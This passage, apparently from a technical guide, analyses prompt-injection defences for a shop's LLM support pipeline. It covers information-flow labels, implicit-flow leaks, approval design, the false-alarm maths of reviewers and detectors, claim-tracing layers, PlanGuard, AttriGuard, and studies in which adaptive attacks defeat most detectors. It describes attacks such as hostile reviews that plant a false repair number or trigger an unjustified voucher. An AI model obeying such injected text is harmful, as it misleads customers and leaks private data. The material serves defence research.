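Without labels, an injected instruction can make the quarantined model quote the notes in its answer. With labels, the software treats the answer as private because the model was given the notes, and refuses to send it. This is secure however the quarantined model behaves, but the software also refuses to send an honest answer that doesn't mention the notes. A refused message can still reveal the notes if it appears in a log that the attacker can read, but not if the log names only the tool.

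The design with a branch fails because of an implicit flow. Both 1 and 0 are public constants, so either message passes the check. But the attacker's email can make the quarantined model choose 1 only if the notes have a certain content, and the attacker then learns from the message whether they do. Labels that track data flow but not control flow are therefore insufficient for any plan in which a private value determines which message an outsider receives.

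These labels represent CaMeL's normal mode. In its strict mode, values carry the labels of the conditions that control them. Dongol says strict mode is designed to close this channel but did not test it.

The verdicts cover only leaks, and an unjustified voucher leaks nothing, so they don't show whether the voucher attack would work. But the structure is the same, because an untrusted answer determines which of two permitted actions is taken, and labels on the arguments alone don't reveal that influence.

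Dongol's results also apply to how software asks for approval. Suppose a user approves a reply, and the software records only that the agent may send one message. An injected instruction can make the agent use that approval to send private data, and the software then refuses to send the user's reply. If the user approves the exact message, the agent can send only that message, although an attacker who can measure when it arrives might still learn something. Likewise, an employee of the shop should approve a €20 voucher for a particular customer, not just the next voucher.

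### What a fixed graph makes easier

The biggest drawback of information-flow control is that it tends to mark almost everything as untrusted. An agent keeps earlier results in its context, so one untrusted email affects every later decision unless the software hides the email. In a fixed pipeline, each model call starts with a new context and inherits trust labels only from the steps whose output it uses, so step 1 stays trusted even after step 3 processes untrusted reviews.

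The shop can also work out these labels before the pipeline handles any messages, because the support pipeline has only three routes. Its programmer can see that the voucher will always fail the check on the route with reviews, and can move the voucher decision to a separate model call that doesn't read them. That call has to run at least on every route where a voucher is possible. The check then passes as long as the shop trusts the customer's message, and no model uses tokens to reason about the policy. An agent can't know in advance what labels its tools' results will have, so PRUDENTIA has to plan around the policy during each run.

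Implicit flows are also easier to find in advance. Suppose a plan sends an outsider a message only if a private value is yes. When the value is no, the outsider can infer it from the absence of a message, but the software has no action to check. A programmer who can see both branches can spot this leak before the pipeline runs.

Labels assigned before the run, however, have to be based on the worst case. The route for product pages and reviews counts as untrusted even when step 2 retrieves only pages that the shop wrote. Labelling each document during the run would allow the voucher in those cases, but an attacker could then block honest customers' vouchers by getting his review retrieved.

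Writing the policy is less work for a pipeline with two consequential actions than for an agent with dozens of tools. The shop still has to decide how far to trust each source, and a fixed graph doesn't help with that. For instance, the shop might mistakenly label product descriptions supplied by a manufacturer as its own, and every later check would rely on the wrong label.

A fixed graph doesn't by itself reduce the number of approvals either. If the shop wants reviews to count in voucher decisions, an employee has to approve every voucher on that route. Kolluri and colleagues warn that people who get too many approval requests start approving them without thinking. An employee who has approved fifty legitimate vouchers in a row may well approve the attacker's too.

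## Reviewing steps and injection detectors inside the pipeline

The shop could have another model call check each reply and proposed voucher before an employee sees them. A reviewing step reads another step's output and passes it on, stops it or sends it back. An injection detector is a narrower check, usually a small classifier that looks for hostile instructions in a text. Either can catch errors that the graph permits, such as the false repair number. But these verdicts also come from a model, so they can be wrong, and hostile text can influence them.

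### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose a reviewer between steps 3 and 4 stops 90% of the replies that an attack has spoiled, along with 2% of the good ones. If attacks spoil one reply in 1,000, then out of 100,000 replies the reviewer stops 90 of the 100 spoiled ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 good ones. That is about 22 good replies for each bad one. If p is the share of bad replies, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the number of good replies stopped per bad one caught is

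f(1 − p) / (d·p).

About one in every 23 stopped replies would contain an attack. The reviewer would need a false-alarm rate below 0.1% to stop no more good replies than spoiled ones. Even then, ten spoiled replies would reach customers.

Ordinary errors are much more common than attacks. The support pipeline in the earlier example got 19% of its replies wrong. If the reviewer had the same two rates for those errors, it would catch 17,100 bad replies and stop 1,620 good ones, or about one good reply for every ten bad ones. A reviewer that stops too many good replies to work well as an attack detector can therefore still be useful for catching ordinary errors.

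Real detectors can make an agent complete far fewer tasks even when nobody attacks. In tests by He and colleagues on AgentDojo, an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 57.6% of its tasks undefended and 34.8% with PIGuard, a classifier built to detect injections. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences of various kinds and found none that combined trustworthy protection, high task completion and low delay. Many defences looked good on existing benchmarks because they withheld context that the benchmark tasks didn't need but realistic tasks often do.

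### What the reviewer reads

A reviewer that reads only the reply can't tell that the repair number is false. If it also reads the reviews, it may see where the number came from, but the attacker can then write a review aimed at the reviewer. It would do better to check the reply against the shop's own repair page, which the attacker can't edit. The shop doesn't need a model to check phone numbers, because code can compare each number in the reply with the shop's own list.

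Likewise, a reviewer can't notice that step 1's summary has weakened a customer's requirement unless it reads her original message.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites a theoretical result that supports this: without new signals from outside, a chain of delegated decisions can do no better than a single ideal decision maker with the same information. It also cites experiments in which agents running on the same model tended to fail together.

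A shared model makes the reviewer's approval worth less. Suppose again that 81% of replies are right and that the reviewer approves 98% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The share of approved replies that are right is

0.81 × 0.98 / (0.81 × 0.98 + 0.19 × 0.10) ≈ 98%.

Now suppose that half of the wrong replies come from a misreading that the reviewer shares, so it approves all of those. It then approves 55% of wrong replies, and only 88% of the approved replies are right. Using a different model as the reviewer may avoid some of these shared errors, but two different models can also accept the same false claim.

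Xie and colleagues tested self-review in their multi-agent systems by having each agent check and revise its own output before sending it. When the attacker had phrased a false claim to look like a normal part of the work, the final result was free of it in only 0.8% to 19.2% of runs. Separate reviewer roles didn't reliably stop such claims from spreading either. The ten-agent pipeline described earlier had three checking agents but rarely recovered from attacks.

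### Where to put the check

A detector placed right after retrieval can remove a hostile review before any model in the support pipeline reads it. A false alarm there removes only one review rather than blocking the whole reply. However, the detector has to judge each review without knowing what effect it will have, and false alarms add up across reviews. If step 2 fetches ten reviews and the detector wrongly removes 2% of harmless ones, about 18% of questions lose at least one review. A detector that looks for commands may also miss the false claim behind the voucher attack.

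A check just before an action can judge a specific proposal, such as a voucher for a particular customer and complaint. It can compare the proposal with the customer's order record, and it runs only when the pipeline proposes a voucher. A reviewer at the end of the pipeline would be too late to stop the voucher from going out.

A check at the end can catch bad replies from any cause, including a wrong lookup in step 1. It works best when developers can specify in code exactly what must not leave the system. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence configurations with more than 20,000 attacks, using an automated attacker that tried to extract secrets from a model and learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in application code that checked each response before delivery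 let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The shop could block unknown phone numbers in the same way, but it can't list every possible false statement about a coffee machine.

### Tracing claims between steps

Xie and colleagues put their check on every message between agents. The layer leaves the connections alone and aims to make each agent less likely to adopt a false claim and more likely to drop one, the two rates in their propagation model. It handles each message as follows:

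1. A model splits the message into claims that are small enough to check separately.
2. A smaller model compares each claim with a lineage graph, which records where earlier claims came from, how they depend on each other and which ones the system has confirmed.
3. Claims that follow from confirmed ones pass. If a claim contradicts a confirmed one, the layer blocks the message and returns it to the sender with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it.
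4. What happens to the remaining, uncertain claims depends on the mode. The cheapest mode forwards them with a warning tag. The balanced mode verifies those from influential agents, such as summarizers, and the strict mode verifies all of them, using a knowledge base and a model.

After the maximum number of rewrites, the layer drops claims that still contradict confirmed ones and forwards uncertain claims with a warning.

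The researchers tested the layer on one chain, one star and one mesh framework, each with three phrasings of the false claim. The table gives averages over these nine combinations. A run is safe if its final result is usable and doesn't contain the false claim.

| Check | Runs without final infection | Safe runs | Tokens per safe run | Time per safe run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review by each agent | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 s |
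| Message layer, cheapest mode | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 s |
| Message layer, balanced mode | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 s |
| Message layer, strict mode | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 s |
| Guardrail that judges whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 s |
| Check on routes between agents | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 s |

The paper's main claim is that the layer prevents final infection in at least 89% of runs in every mode. That figure is the average for the mode with the least verification, whose results for individual combinations range from 58.3% to 100%. A third of the combinations used a plainly worded claim, which rarely succeeded even without a defence. Excluding them lowers that mode's average to about 86%. In the star framework, each of the three modes prevented infection in 76.7% of runs against one type of attack, so the extra verification made no difference there.

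The checks in the last two rows of the table prevented most infections, but usually by stopping the work, so it isn't enough to count infections.

In a separate test of the layer's parts, undefended runs used 7,365 tokens and took 41 seconds. The layer's overhead is therefore roughly three to eight times the tokens and four to five times the time, although the two tests may not be comparable. Detecting a false claim does little good unless the pipeline acts on it. When the researchers kept the screening but removed the blocking and rollback, only 3.1% of runs avoided infection, compared with 2.2% with no defence.

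For the shop, the outcome would depend largely on which claims the layer had already confirmed. If it had confirmed the shop's repair number, the false number would contradict it. Otherwise, the cheapest mode would forward the false number with a warning. Xie and colleagues also left the study of attackers who adapt to the layer to later work.

### Does the action follow from the request?

Two other defences examine proposed actions. *PlanGuard* compares an agent's tool calls with those of a planner that never sees untrusted text. It reduced the attack success rate from 72.8% to 0% on InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 attacks. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V3.2 and was told to obey any command it found in a tool's output, so 72.8% is not a normal rate for that model.

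On its own, exact matching against the plan also stopped every attack, but it falsely flagged 27% to 38% of harmless cases. Adding the model that judges arguments that differ from the plan reduced the false alarm rate to 1.49%. If one action in 1,000 were an attack, the full system would still block about 15 harmless actions for each attack.

The model that judges arguments also reads the agent's explanation of its action, which the agent may have written after reading hostile text. The paper reports no test with an attacker who tries to exploit this.

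AttriGuard, by He and colleagues, tests whether an agent would still take an action if the retrieved text were worded less like instructions. Whenever the agent proposes a tool call, the system runs the model again with the same request and past actions, but with the tool results rewritten. The rewriting turns structured data into prose and direct commands into reports of what the text says, while trying to keep the facts. If the second run proposes the same call, the system executes the original. If only the arguments differ, a model decides whether to allow the call. If the call doesn't reappear, the system blocks it.

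AttriGuard reduced attack success to 0% on AgentDojo in tests with four models and four fixed attacks. The table shows its effect without an attack and the average time per task under one of the attacks.

| Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, AttriGuard | Time, undefended | Time, AttriGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.6% | 67.4% | 11 s | 32 s |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8% | 54.4% | 14 s | 41 s |

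Long tasks gave more chances for false alarms. On travel tasks, which needed up to 18 tool calls, Llama's completion rate fell by about 20%.

The researchers excluded attacks that only change the text of an answer, so the defence does not cover the false repair number. They also excluded tasks in which the user lets untrusted content fully determine the action the attacker wants. The voucher variant is close to this, because the reviews are meant to count as evidence. A false report of a known fault would probably survive the rewriting, and step 3 could answer yes both times.

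### When the attacker adapts

The 0% rates for PlanGuard and AttriGuard come from fixed attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against users trying to get a model to produce harmful content. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

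Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four injection detectors in the study, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. MELON compares an agent's tool calls with those from a second run without the user's request. Attacks against it succeeded 76% of the time, or 95% when the attacker knew how it worked. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem. The study also included a competition with more than 500 participants, who together succeeded in every scenario tested.

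The automated attacker had an unusual advantage against the detectors because it had access to their confidence scores. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with five models, using an attacker that had much less information. It made a small number of attempts and was told only whether they succeeded, not which defence was in use. Three studies have now tested PIGuard against adaptive attacks.

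| Study | Agent's model | What the attacker learned | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Detector's score and verdict | – | 71% |
| He and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Defence's design and decisions | 4.9% | 52.5% |
| He and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Defence's design and decisions | 0% | 55.7% |
| Ma and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Success or failure | 0% | 28.0% |

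The success rates fall as the attacker gets less information, although the tasks, models and number of attempts also differed. Even the lowest rate is far above what the fixed attacks achieved.

AttriGuard held up better in its own developers' adaptive test. With up to 200 attempts per case, attacks succeeded in 4 of 61 cases with Gemini and 6 of 61 with Llama. Raising the limit to 500 attempts with Gemini didn't increase the number of successes. In all the successful cases, the attacker's goal was to make the agent visit a certain website, which could pass for a reasonable part of the user's task. With only 61 cases, however, the Gemini result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 16%, and other researchers may find attacks that the developers missed.

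Ma and colleagues also found that attacks worked far more often when the user let the retrieved text determine which action to take. Fixed pipelines rarely leave that choice open, which may make them less vulnerable to these attacks, but the study tested only agents.

### Measured rates and enforced limits

Five defences in AutoDojo kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on GPT-4o-mini, but only Progent also held against adaptive attacks. Progent uses code to check every tool call against rules about which tools and arguments the task may use. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent separately. Progent reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack designed to get past it succeeded 2.6% of the time. The adapted attack may have been weak, since it did no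 better than the fixed ones. The paper used one attack template and a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and acknowledges that the result doesn't establish that such defences are harder to beat.

Still, there is reason to expect a difference, because a detector's success rate is measured on particular attacks and can change with new wording, while the limits of a fixed graph hold for any wording. PlanGuard's rule against tools outside the plan also holds for any wording, but the verdict of the model that judges arguments can change with it. Label-based policy checks don't depend on recognising an attack either.

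None of these limits can tell whether a permitted reply is true, so the shop still has a use for checks that judge text.

Defenders of detectors also reply that a defence can be useful even if some attacks get past it. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors stop some unsophisticated attacks, and Narisetty and colleagues value them as one layer among several. Suppose one hostile review in 20 would fool step 3, and the shop adds a detector that removes 90% of hostile reviews. If the reviews that fool step 3 are no more likely than other hostile reviews to pass the detector, the attacker needs 200 reviews on average instead of 20, which gives the shop many more chances to notice him and close his account.

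More attempts help an attacker even against strong models. In tests by Kurakin and colleagues, the strongest attacker succeeded against the most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, in 13% of cases with 150 attempts and in 34% with the full budget. But an attacker who can run a copy of the shop's detector can practise on it without posting anything.

The shop can also reduce the harm from false alarms. When a reply is flagged, code could have step 3 write a new one using only the shop's own pages. The 1,998 customers whose good replies were flagged would then each get a somewhat less informative answer instead of none. An attacker could set off the alarm on purpose, but that would only remove the reviews, including his own, from the answer.
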